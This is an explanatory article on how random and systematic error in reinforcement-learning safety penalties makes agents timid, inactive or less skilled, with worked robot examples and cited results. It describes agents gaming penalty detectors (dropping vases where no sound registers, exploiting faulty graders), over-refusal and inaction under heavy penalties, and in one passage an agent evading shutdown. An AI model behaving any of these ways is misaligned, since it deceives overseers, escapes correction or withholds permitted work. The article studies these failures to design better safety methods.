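# How noisy safety penalties distort what reinforcement learners learn

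## What a safety penalty is and how it can be noisy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer chooses a reward that tracks success at the task, such as points in a game, correct answers to sums or parcels delivered. An agent rewarded only for the task tends to learn careless ways of doing it, so designers often add a *safety penalty*, an amount subtracted from the reward whenever a detector flags the agent's behaviour as unsafe.

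Detectors make mistakes, and one worry about this practice is that the mistakes do damage out of proportion to their number. An agent that learns from a noisy penalty might avoid whole parts of its task, stop acting, or end up without skills it would otherwise have had, all without becoming any safer. Whether that happens depends a great deal on what "noisy" means. Studies use the word for several different faults, some of which would make an agent just as timid without any noise.

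### A robot that tidies and breaks things

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. We can introduce the basic terms with a version of this robot that gets a reward for each surface it tidies and a penalty for each object it breaks.

A learner's *policy* is the probability it gives each action in each situation. Its *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a reward of 1 with a discount factor of 0.99 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A two-step detour around the vase therefore lowers the return, but breaking the vase doesn't lower it unless the reward includes a penalty for the damage.

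The robot cannot tell in advance what an action will lead to, so it has to try some. This is called *exploration*, in contrast to exploiting whatever has worked best so far. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Exploration matters for penalties because the robot receives readings only for the actions it takes. A few bad readings can make it avoid the top shelf, and it then gets few new readings there.

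*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The robot acts out an episode and adds up the return. An update then makes the actions that led to a high return more probable and those that led to a low return less probable. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these methods, in this way. The update doesn't depend on why a return was low. A visit to the shelf that ends in a broken vase and one that ends in a false alarm push the policy in the same direction, and by the same amount if the penalty was the same. Because updates are based on a sample of episodes, they can vary widely from one sample to the next, so many methods also train a *critic*, a learned estimate of future rewards or penalties, to steady them.

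### A price or a limit

Write R for the task reward and C for the measured harm. The simplest arrangement trains the agent on

R − λC

where λ, the *penalty weight*, sets how many points of task reward one unit of harm cancels. Suppose that tidying the top shelf earns 10 points, that the robot breaks something on one visit in twenty, and that λ is 100. The average charge is 5, so a visit is worth 5 points on balance. Staying on the charging dock earns nothing and costs nothing. The dock is a *penalty-free option*, and the shelf beats it. At λ = 300 the average charge is 15, and the dock wins.

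The other arrangement fixes a limit d and lets the penalty weight vary, so the agent maximises expected R while keeping expected C at or below d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to state safety requirements, with a separate limit for each kind of cost, and recent work such as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the accompanying test suite, illustrates it with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed, high enough earnings per trip make reckless driving worthwhile. Under a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. A penalty weight that rises when the agent breaks the limit and falls when the agent keeps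 it is called a *multiplier*.

The two forms can lead to different behavior on the same shelf. If the robot may cause at most 0.025 breakages per round, its best policy is to visit the shelf on half its rounds. No fixed λ singles out this policy, because every visit is worthwhile when λ is below 200 and none is when λ is above it. A multiplier would hover around 200.

### Where the charge comes from

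*Impact penalties* charge the agent for how far it changes its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, wrote the general form as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation from a *reference state*. The obvious reference is the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such a robot would resist every change in the office, including changes that other people make. Comparing with what would have happened had the robot stood still removes that problem and brings in others, since standing still is hardly passive for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. (SafeLife, a later suite of simulated worlds, exists largely to test penalties of this kind.)

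*Constraint costs* count bad events separately from reward, so that a limit can be set on them. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot incurs a cost each time it runs into clutter. The simulator tracks every object, so the count is exact, and any noise must come from elsewhere, such as the critic's estimates of future cost.

*Harm classifiers* are trained models that score behaviour as harmful. Ray and colleagues noted that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does this from human preferences. It also adds a training term that spreads out the estimated costs, because the policy learns little from a flat cost signal. Some of the variance in a penalty is therefore information rather than noise. Harm classifiers matter most for language models, where one suspected result is *over-refusal*,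 the refusal of harmless requests.

### Four faults that pass for noise

Suppose the robot's breakage detector is a microphone.

Static in the microphone is *random error*. It adds points to some readings and takes them off others, afresh each time, with no pattern to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a study of faulty graders for language models, defined it as error that is independent of the question and the answer once the true verdict is given. If the static averages zero, policy-gradient theory is reassuring. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved that zero-mean reward noise leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average. It only adds variance, by at most

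σ²HW² / K(1 − γ)²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, H the length of an episode, W² a measure of how strongly the policy responds to its parameters, γ the discount factor and K the number of episodes. Four times as many episodes cut this bound to a quarter. The theorem is about a single update, though, from a policy held fixed. It leaves open where a long run of noisy updates will take a robot that chooses its own data.

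*Systematic error* recurs for the same kind of input. Suppose the shelf holds mugs that clink on one harmless visit in ten, and the microphone registers every clink as a breakage. At λ = 100, the average penalty rises from 5 to 14.5, about as much as if the designer had tripled λ, and visiting the shelf now loses points on average. More episodes do not correct this. Timor and colleagues showed that the expected squared error of the gradient splits into a variance term, which shrinks with K, and a bias term, which does not. The bias term depends on how the error *differs* between behaviours. An extra penalty of one point on every step of a fixed-length round, including steps at the dock, does not change what the robot should do.

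Systematic error can also cause missed penalties. If vases that fall silently on carpet go unpenalized, the robot can learn to drop them there. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders in language-model training and concluded that whether the learner can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they could also lower final accuracy when the training budget was fixed.

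*Rare but large costs* can make a penalty noisy even when the detector is perfect. If the breakables are replaced with one antique vase that falls on one visit in a thousand, at a penalty of 5,000 points, the average penalty per visit is still 5. But about nine times in ten, a run of 100 visits will contain no accident, and the estimated penalty will be zero. Otherwise the estimate will be at least ten times too high. A better microphone would not help, because the randomness comes from the office itself. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that, by contrast, when nearly every episode incurs some cost, the relative variance of the cost estimate stays bounded and falls in inverse proportion to the number of episodes.

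Finally, the penalty may be *accurate but too heavy*. Lindner and colleagues warned that too large a λ restricts effects the task requires, and that the usual tuning method, lowering λ in steps until the robot behaves, can jump straight from a value that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour. Ray and colleagues warned that an agent may learn nothing if the penalty is too severe. Something similar happens when safety has absolute priority. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tested planners, which are not learners, on a route where reaching the goal meant either leaving a lane or crossing a forbidden zone. A planner that put the constraints first kept both rules in every episode but never reached the goal, even though it was given exact distances to the lane and the zone.

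### Why a frozen classifier is both noisy and biased

A harm classifier's errors can be systematic on each recording yet look random across many. Its weights are frozen during the robot's training, so it makes the same error every time it scores the same recording. That error is a bias, and averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce it. Across a thousand different recordings, however, some scores may be too high and others too low, with an average error near zero, and an engineer could reasonably describe that pattern as noise.

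Language models that act as judges vary a little between runs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ten runs of a single judge on the same sample gave scores with a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the metric, while three different judges differed by 0.10 to 0.22. Averaging repeated runs of one judge reduces only the smaller variation, between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging over repetitions shrinks the random components of error, while the component due to the choice of model or scoring method shrinks only if one averages over several models or methods.

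How an error affects the learner depends on whether the learner meets the same kind of input again, which it usually does. The robot returns to the mugs, and whatever it learns from one mug carries over to the next. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a grader's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. A frozen classifier's mistakes can still act like random error if they don't depend on anything the policy can respond to. Egashira and colleagues' definitions suggest that random and systematic error can be told apart by the *false positive rate*, the share of acceptable behaviour that wrongly receives the penalty. This rate stays constant through training if the error is random, but can drift if the error is systematic, as the learner comes to trigger the mistakes or avoid them.

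### What counts as a distortion

Policies tend to avoid actions with large cost estimates, as *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) notes in passing, and a penalty is meant to have this effect. *Avoiding part of a task* becomes a distortion when the robot skips a shelf that would be worth tidying at the true breakage rate. *Inaction* is the extreme case, in which the robot stays on the dock. In *loss of ability*, the robot still attempts the work but does it worse, because it never learned to handle crockery or has unlearned how.

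A wrong penalty need not lead to any of these. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy-gradient learner and found that outputs with a reward below the policy's initial average generally gain no probability, whether or not they deserved the low score. This does little harm when a better output exists, such as when the microphone wrongly penalises one way of dusting and the robot has another just as good. It does more harm when the microphone wrongly penalises dusting the top shelf, because the robot has no substitute for that task.

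Testing the claim that learners become timid "without becoming safer" requires a measure of safety other than the penalty, because training lowers the measured penalty by any available means. A robot that drops vases on carpet may be penalized less and less while it keeps breaking them at the same rate. The penalty also falls for a robot that has stopped touching mugs, though it may break just as much as before. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a separate measure by giving each of its small test worlds a performance function hidden from the agent. In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, and the hidden function deducts 5 or 10 if it has pushed a box against a wall or into a corner on the way. Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic for a similar reason, since known answers let them run an exact checker alongside the faulty one.

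An evaluation should report both how much the robot tidied and how much it actually broke. A single hidden score is not quite enough. Leike and colleagues noted that an agent that does nothing can score lower on theirs than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Counting only breakages has the opposite problem, because a robot that stays on its dock breaks nothing and gets a perfect score.

### What a clean test would need

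To blame random error for a distortion, an experiment has to hold the average penalty for every action fixed and change only its variance. The most common way of adding noise, flipping a share of the detector's verdicts at random, fails this. If the microphone wrongly charges a share p of clean visits and misses a share q of breakages, the average reading is

p + (1 − p − q) × true breakage rate

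With both shares at 10 per cent, a true rate of 0.05 becomes 0.14. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) both derive this shift for language models with right-or-wrong rewards. The shift does less harm there because GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer against others to the same prompt, so the constant p cancels and the flips mainly weaken the signal. But p does not cancel for a robot with a dock where the detector never penalizes it.

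The shelf, which always earns 10 points, then looks like this:

| Detector and weight | Average charge per visit | Standard deviation | Average gain over the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, λ = 100 | 5 | 22 | +5 |
| Same, plus zero-mean static (s.d. 100) | 5 | 102 | +5 |
| Exact, one rare vase at 5,000 points | 5 | 158 | +5 |
| Clinking mugs, λ = 100 | 14.5 | 35 | −4.5 |
| Random flips of 10%, λ = 100 | 14 | 35 | −4 |
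| Exact, λ = 300 | 15 | 65 | −5 |

A robot that skips the shelf in any of the last three rows has responded correctly to the average penalty it received. Only a comparison of the first two rows isolates random error, and the detector must be able to report negative penalties, because cutting readings off at zero would raise the average again. If the robot leaves the shelf under static but stays with the exact detector, and a separate count shows no fewer breakages per surface tidied, then random error caused it to leave.

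*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adds zero-mean noise to the reward of a simulated industrial process. The noise's variance grows near the limits of the operating range, which makes rewards there less predictable but no worse on average. However, the learner is explicitly penalized for variance, so avoiding those regions would be the intended behavior.

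## Why learners avoid options with unpredictable penalties

A robot that chooses its own data can end up avoiding the noisy parts of its task, even though zero-mean noise leaves a single policy-gradient update correct on average. Suppose noise adds a large penalty to the robot's first visit to the top shelf. If the robot then stays away, it never finds out that the reading was wrong. If the noise had made the shelf look better than it is, the robot would have gone back, taken more readings and corrected the mistake.

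This asymmetry is the *hot stove effect*, which Denrell and March (2001) proposed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* to explain why people and organisations seem so averse to risk and change. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will never do it again, but won't jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March showed that any process that repeats whatever has worked so far is biased against risky and novel options, even if nobody involved dislikes risk.

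### How often a good option gets dropped

Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and an option's true value is 1, but noise in its penalty has a standard deviation of 2. The learner tries the option n times and drops it if its average score is below 0. That average has a standard deviation of 2/√n, so 0 is √n/2 standard deviations below the true value. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance of wrongly dropping the option is about 31 per cent after one try, 16 per cent after four and 2 per cent after sixteen.

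These figures assume that the learner waits and then judges the option once, but many learners judge after every try. A learner that drops the option the first time its running average falls below 0 has about a 47 per cent chance of dropping it at some point. Roughly two thirds of these drops happen on the first try.

An option truly worth −1, with the same noise, also has a 31 per cent chance of misleading the learner after one try, in this case by looking better than 0. But the learner then keeps trying it, and the average is certain to fall below 0 eventually. The learner therefore always corrects its overestimate of the bad option, which it doesn't do when it underestimates the good one.

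A learner's chance of wrongly abandoning a better option depends on how large the noise is compared with that option's advantage. The robot's shelf was worth 5 points more than the dock, with a standard deviation of about 22 points per visit under the exact detector and about 102 with static added. To reduce the chance of wrongly abandoning the shelf to 2 per cent, the robot needs roughly 75 visits with the exact detector and 1,700 with static.

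Even a cleverer learner would wrongly abandon some options, because never doing so would mean trying bad ones endlessly. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) analyses a decision-maker that weighs the value of further information optimally, and proves that it switches from experimenting to avoiding only after a bad outcome. Denrell's *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a learner with no dislike of risk can come to prefer a sure thing to an uncertain option with the same average payoff, even if it follows an optimal learning policy.

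### Sampling less is enough

Most reinforcement learners never drop an option completely, because they keep exploring a little. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias remains even if a bad start only leads to fewer tries.

His example is an option whose payoffs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. It then averages all the payoffs. Although each payoff is an unbiased draw, the expected final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative average. With a standard deviation of 5, the expected final average is −0.705.

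The bias arises because later samples dilute a lucky start much more than an unlucky one. A learner whose first two samples average +1 takes ten more, which add zero on average, so its final average is expected to be 2/12, or about 0.17. A learner whose first two samples average −1 takes only one more, so its final average is expected to be −2/3. Taking more samples after a bad start than after a good one would reverse the bias. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) also explains the bias this way, with lucky histories reverting to the mean while unlucky ones stay low.

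There is a general formula for this. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, proved that the expected error of an option's average is

−Cov(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

so the average is too low whenever a better-looking option gets more tries, which is how nearly every sensible learner behaves. The formula applies to an option picked in advance. Someone who picks out the best-looking option afterwards adds an upward bias, and the total can have either sign.

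Denrell also considered Bayesian learners, which start from a prior belief and weight each observation correctly. Their estimates are correct on average across learners. But when the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed, more than half of the learners end up with estimates below the prior mean, and a minority end up well above it. A developer who trains one robot is therefore more likely than not to get one that underrates the shelf. The bias in simple averages fades with more samples, but a learner that has started to avoid an option collects those samples slowly.

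### The boring areas trap

*Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimated value for each action and moves it a fraction of the way towards each new result. This fraction is called the *step size*, and here it was 0.05. The learners faced a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two levers with unknown payoffs. The right-hand lever paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the left-hand lever always paid 0. Every learner started with correct estimates, so it began by pulling the right-hand lever.

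Vivanti and colleagues reported that all 100 learners eventually moved to the worthless left lever and never recovered. They called this the *boring areas trap*, where a boring area is one with low rewards and little variation, such as standing still or driving in circles. Once a run of bad luck has driven a learner there, it leaves only if it underestimates the boring option for a while. That can't happen when the option always gives the same reward. The robot's charging dock is a boring area in this sense, as is any other penalty-free option with a fixed reward.

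The published update rule doesn't explain why this trap would be permanent. It used a discount factor of 0.95, so each lever's estimate included rewards expected later. While a learner stays on the left lever, that lever's estimate should shrink with every pull that pays nothing, until the right lever's estimate is higher again. The trap makes more sense for a learner that tracks only immediate payoffs. With the same step size, its estimate for the right lever would fluctuate around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and would eventually fall below 0. Without further exploration, the learner would then stay on the left lever permanently.

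In another experiment, they varied the noise on both levers, training 50 learners for 10,000 episodes at each setting. When both levers were about equally noisy, every learner ended on the better one. When the worthless lever was much less noisy, most ended on that one, so learners get stuck because of the difference in noise between the levers. In an intermediate example, with standard deviations of 7 and 0.5, a learner got stuck on the worthless lever at episode 40 and escaped at episode 320. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, reused the example to argue that the same thing happens between whole policies, because any reinforcement learner is in effect choosing among policies by their noisy returns.

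Their fix follows from the diagnosis, and it is an odd one: add zero-mean noise to the quiet lever until it is as erratic as the noisy one. Most learners then ended on the right lever. They also tried this on a simulated car in AirSim, a driving simulator, where a neural-network version of Q-learning steered through a suburb using camera images. The car drove for longer with noise added selectively to the quiet situations, and for less time with the same noise added everywhere. That fits the theory, but the measure was the longest drive in the last 20 games, and the test didn't establish that the ordinary car had been caught in a boring area. (They suspected a second cause, that neural value estimates drift towards quiet areas because prediction errors are smaller there. Their bandit had no neural network, so it could show only that the errors were smaller.)

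### Convergence, eventually

Under the conditions of Q-learning's convergence theorem, zero-mean noise in the penalty does not change the values the learner eventually reaches. For problems with finitely many states and actions, *Reinforcement Learning* states that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite. A step size of 1/n on the nth try meets both step-size conditions. The infinite sum lets an estimate recover from a bad start, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) contains a formalised proof of convergence for step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν at step t, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

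The theorem doesn't contradict the hot stove effect, because its conditions exclude a learner that stops trying some actions. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the condition on the sum of step sizes already requires infinitely many visits to every state and action. The theorem also doesn't cover Vivanti and colleagues' learners, because they kept a constant step size.

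*Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) shows that exploration may fade, provided that the visits never stop and the step sizes are chosen to match. A learner can meet the first condition with very few visits. For example, a learner with two options meets it by picking at random with probability 1/t in round t and otherwise taking the option that looks better. If one option looks worse throughout, the learner will try it only about seven times in the first million rounds, whereas the robot with the static in its microphone needed 1,700 visits. Each further try takes about seven times as many rounds as have already passed.

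*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves that when this kind of learner chooses between a lever that always pays 0 and one that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability, its chance of choosing the steady lever approaches 1. The argument tracks the running total of the noisy lever's payoffs. While the total is positive, the learner pulls that lever nearly every round, so the total changes quickly and soon crosses zero. While the total is negative, the learner pulls the lever only when it explores, so the total barely changes. The total is therefore negative almost all of the time.

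In that example, the two levers are equally good on average, so avoiding the noisy one doesn't reduce the learner's average reward. If the noisy lever is better, Haupt and Narayanan's learner eventually settles on it. But when they simulated a noisy lever worth 0.1 more than the steady one, the learner preferred the steady lever for a long time. A robot with a fixed amount of training may finish before such an aversion fades.

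### Learners that lean towards noise

Some methods deliberately retry options they know little about. An *optimistic* learner adds a bonus to each option's average, typically proportional to √(log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has tried the option. The bonus grows while an option goes untried, until the learner tries it again. Haupt and Narayanan proved that a large enough bonus removes the aversion to noise, and a simulation showed that a very small bonus can be too weak to do so. Another of their corrections, which works for two options, gives extra weight to results from choices the learner was unlikely to make.

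Denrell and March pointed out that all such protections make a learner slower to give up on bad options as well as good ones. If the early penalties were accurate, an optimistic robot will break more objects before the penalties change its behavior.

Noise can also attract a learner by accident. Q-learning values an action by its reward plus the estimated value of the best action available afterwards. The highest of several noisy estimates is probably one that is too high by luck, so even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one isn't. This is *maximisation bias*. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, give its size for M equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ. Before discounting, the overestimate averages

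τ(M − 1) / (M + 1)

or about 0.78τ for eight actions. It grows with the noise, so a room full of unpredictable penalties can look more attractive than it is. With a single action it is zero, which means that one noisy shelf gets no such lift.

Lan and colleagues tested this with a start state that offers two moves. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with eight actions, each with a very noisy reward that averages either +0.1 or −0.1. With +0.1, ordinary Q-learning found the better route fastest because it overestimates the noisy actions, while Double Q-learning, a variant designed to err on the low side, settled on the wrong route. With −0.1, every method eventually learned to go right, but Double Q-learning was quickest because overestimating the noisy actions keeps a learner going left for longer.

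Many methods for controlling robots lean the opposite way. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proposed training two critics and using the lower estimate, to stop overestimates from building up. If the two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56s on average. Fujimoto and colleagues noted that this creates a preference for states with low-variance estimates, which they considered an advantage because it makes updates safer and more stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same technique in SAC, another actor-critic method, and argues that underestimates are usually less harmful, because they may slow learning down while overestimates pull the policy towards rewards that don't exist. Accepting underestimates is reasonable in general,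 but less attractive when the alternative is a dock whose value both critics estimate almost exactly, because then only the useful options are undervalued.

### When avoidance wins

The outcome therefore depends on how the learner is set up, and for one simple learner we can calculate exactly when it will come to prefer a steady option over a better but noisy one. This learner has a constant step size α, and it chooses between the two options with a probability that depends on the gap between their estimated values. A parameter β sets how strongly the gap affects the choice. At β = 0 the learner chooses at random, and at very high β it nearly always takes the option with the higher estimate. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) applies this model to a steady option worth 1 and a noisy option worth 1.5 on average,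 with a standard deviation of 1. The learner ends up preferring the steady option if α(β + 1) is greater than 2.

For other values, the same model gives a long-run probability of choosing the noisy option of

1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − D))), where D = αβσ² / (2(2 − α))

Here g is the noisy option's true advantage and σ is the standard deviation of its noise, which is assumed to be normal. The learner behaves as if someone had subtracted D points from the noisy option. In other words, zero-mean noise has the same effect as an extra penalty proportional to its variance, and avoidance wins when that extra penalty is larger than g. (The penalty itself stays right on average here. Some penalty formulas also shift the average, which is a separate problem.)

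We can apply this to the robot's shelf, where g is 5, with a step size of 0.05 and β set to 0.1 per point:

| Detector | Step size | D, in points | Share of rounds spent on the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.05 | 0.6 | 61% |
| Exact plus zero-mean static | 0.05 | 13.4 | 30% |
| Exact plus zero-mean static | 0.005 | 1.3 | 59% |

The average penalty per visit is the same in every row, so the drop from 61 to 30 per cent is due to random error alone. The robot breaks fewer objects in the second row only because it tidies less, and one visit in twenty still ends in a breakage. A step size ten times smaller nearly removes the effect, because each estimate then averages over many more readings, but it slows learning. Averaging several readings of each penalty would work in a similar way, but it requires more readings.

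There is some evidence that learners follow this pattern, though it comes from people. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier ran online experiments with 585 participants and estimated α and β for each. In the three tasks where a risky option paid more on average, participants with a higher α(β + 1) chose risky options less often. This is a correlation between fitted parameters and choices, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't rule out other explanations.

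When every option is equally noisy, a learner can't avoid the noise by choosing a quieter one, but the noise can still keep it from learning the task. Lan and colleagues used Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car loses 1 point per time step until it gets up a hill. They replaced the fixed loss with a random one that still averaged 1 point. At a standard deviation of 50, ordinary Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps.

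The noise in all of these examples is roughly symmetric, but penalties for rare accidents are not. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* shows that if an uncertain option has a long tail of bad outcomes, the learner can come to *seek* risk. For example, if the penalty for breaking the antique vase were 15,000 points instead of 5,000, a visit to the shelf would earn 10 points but lose 15 on average, so the robot should stay on its dock. But most robots would get through their first 100 visits without an accident, and in their experience every visit would have earned 10 points.

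## How penalty formulas turn random error into bias

Zero-mean noise leaves the average penalty right only if the penalty formula just adds measurements or multiplies them by constants. Many formulas do other things, such as taking absolute values or replacing negative readings with 0. Suppose a sensor reads +10 or −10 with equal probability when the true value is 0. The readings average 0, but their absolute values average 10, and replacing the negative readings with 0 gives an average of 5. Taking more readings doesn't bring either average closer to 0.

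Some impact penalties take absolute values, and the usual rule for multipliers cuts them off at zero. Less obviously, GRPO divides by a standard deviation, which noise inflates.

### Absolute values in an impact penalty

*Attainable utility preservation* is an impact penalty that lowers an agent's reward for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it so that designers would not have to list every kind of damage. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so the penalty should discourage it even if the designers never mention vases.

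The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the reward it could still collect towards that goal if it took action a in situation s. The charge for the action is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

where the no-op is the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is the task reward minus λ times this charge, after dividing the charge by the sum of the no-op values so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The default was 30 random goals.

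The absolute value makes the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses. A switched-off agent can't pursue any goal, so an agent that evades shutdown gains ability compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. Turner and colleagues also chose the comparison with the no-op so that not acting would carry no penalty.

Both Q values are estimates, though. Suppose a harmless action's two true values are equal, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √2σ, so its absolute value averages 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. The no-op's penalty is exactly 0 however bad the estimate is, because the formula compares that estimate with itself. With a single auxiliary goal, no rescaling, λ = 1 and σ = 5 points, the office robot's penalty for each harmless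 job would average about 5.6 points, so it would choose the charging dock over a job worth 5 points.

In practice, the two errors are probably correlated, because the same table or network produces both estimates for the same situation. Any error they share cancels when the estimates are subtracted. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average penalty for a harmless action is 1.13σ√(1 − ρ), or 0.36σ at a correlation of 0.9.

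The noise adds much less to the charge for actions that do change something. With independent errors, an action whose true charge is 2σ is charged 2.10σ on average, only 0.10σ too much. The gap between this action and a harmless one therefore shrinks from 2σ to 0.97σ. This gives the agent more reason to do nothing and less reason to choose a harmless action over a harmful one. To restore the original gap, a designer would have to double λ, which would also double the charge for harmless actions.

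Using more auxiliary goals doesn't reduce the false penalty, because the formula takes the absolute value for each goal before combining them. If we average the penalties over 30 goals with independent errors, the mean stays at 1.13σ while the standard deviation falls from 0.85σ to 0.16σ. Averaging the differences before taking the absolute value would remove most of the noise, but then a gain on one goal would cancel a loss on another, and the penalty would miss real changes. A better option is to average several independent estimates *for the same goal* before taking the absolute value, since four of them halve the false penalty. Penalizing only losses also halves it, to 0.56σ, but reopens the shutdown loophole.

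In small worlds the bias should fade. Turner and colleagues proved that the penalty converges to its correct value with probability 1 under the usual Q-learning conditions, because the errors in the Q values shrink to nothing. That argument doesn't carry over to the version for larger worlds, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, built with neural networks. They trained the auxiliary network for a million steps and then froze it while the agent learned its task for another 3.9 million. Whatever errors the network had at that point became systematic, so a harmless action that started out with a false charge kept it. (Their agent stopped moving altogether at high values of λ, but a high λ could cause that with perfect estimates too.)

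### Multipliers that cannot fall below zero

The usual rule for updating a multiplier is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit))

where η is the step size. The floor at zero is there because a negative multiplier would pay the agent to cause harm. If the policy is fixed and its average cost is below the limit, the best multiplier is exactly zero, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show. With an exact average cost, the rule would bring the multiplier down to zero and keep it there. With a noisy one, the multiplier keeps bouncing off the floor.

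Suppose the robot may bump into furniture 25 times per round and its policy averages 23 bumps, so the slack is δ = 2. The count varies between rounds with a standard deviation of σ = 20, and the multiplier changes after each round with step size η = 0.05. A round with more than 25 bumps raises the multiplier by the full update, but a round with fewer can lower it only as far as zero. The multiplier is therefore above zero much of the time, although the robot's average is within the limit. The variation between rounds is enough to cause this, even if the bump counter is perfect.

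We can put a bound on this effect by borrowing from the theory of queues. The wait in a queue also rises and falls at random and can't go below zero, and *A Convex Optimization Approach to Discrete Optimal Control* (2017) describes earlier work that identified scaled queue lengths with multipliers of this kind. John Kingman published a bound on the average wait in 1962, according to *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling* (2017). In the form that *MAD dispersion measure makes extremal queue analysis simple* (2019) gives, the average is at most the variance of each random step divided by twice the average downward drift. For the multiplier, that variance is η²σ² and the drift is ηδ, so its average is at most

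ησ² / (2δ)

For the robot, this is 0.05 × 400 / 4, or 5. If the noise is normally distributed, the actual average is about 4.4. A job that earns 8 points and adds two bumps would then look like a loss on average, although the robot could do it and still meet the limit.

| Change to the robot's case | Bound on the average multiplier |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Average of four rounds per update | 1.25 |
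| Step size ten times smaller | 0.5 |
| Slack of 10 bumps instead of 2 | 1 |
| Slack of half a bump | 20 |

The effect of a multiplier of 5 on the task reward depends on the rest of the method. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, because a large multiplier would otherwise make the policy updates too big. At λ = 5, the task reward would then have a weight of one sixth, compared with 1 at λ = 0.

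In practice, the robot becomes more careful as the multiplier rises, so the slack grows and the multiplier comes down again. Some excess caution should remain, though, because the floor at zero discards part of the multiplier's downward moves. Once training has settled, the remaining downward moves must balance the upward ones over a long run, which requires the average measured cost to be *below* the limit. When the limit binds, so that the multiplier fluctuates well above zero, the floor discards nothing and the average measured cost equals the limit. This kind of noise therefore matters mainly for policies that would have met the limit, or nearly met it, without a penalty.

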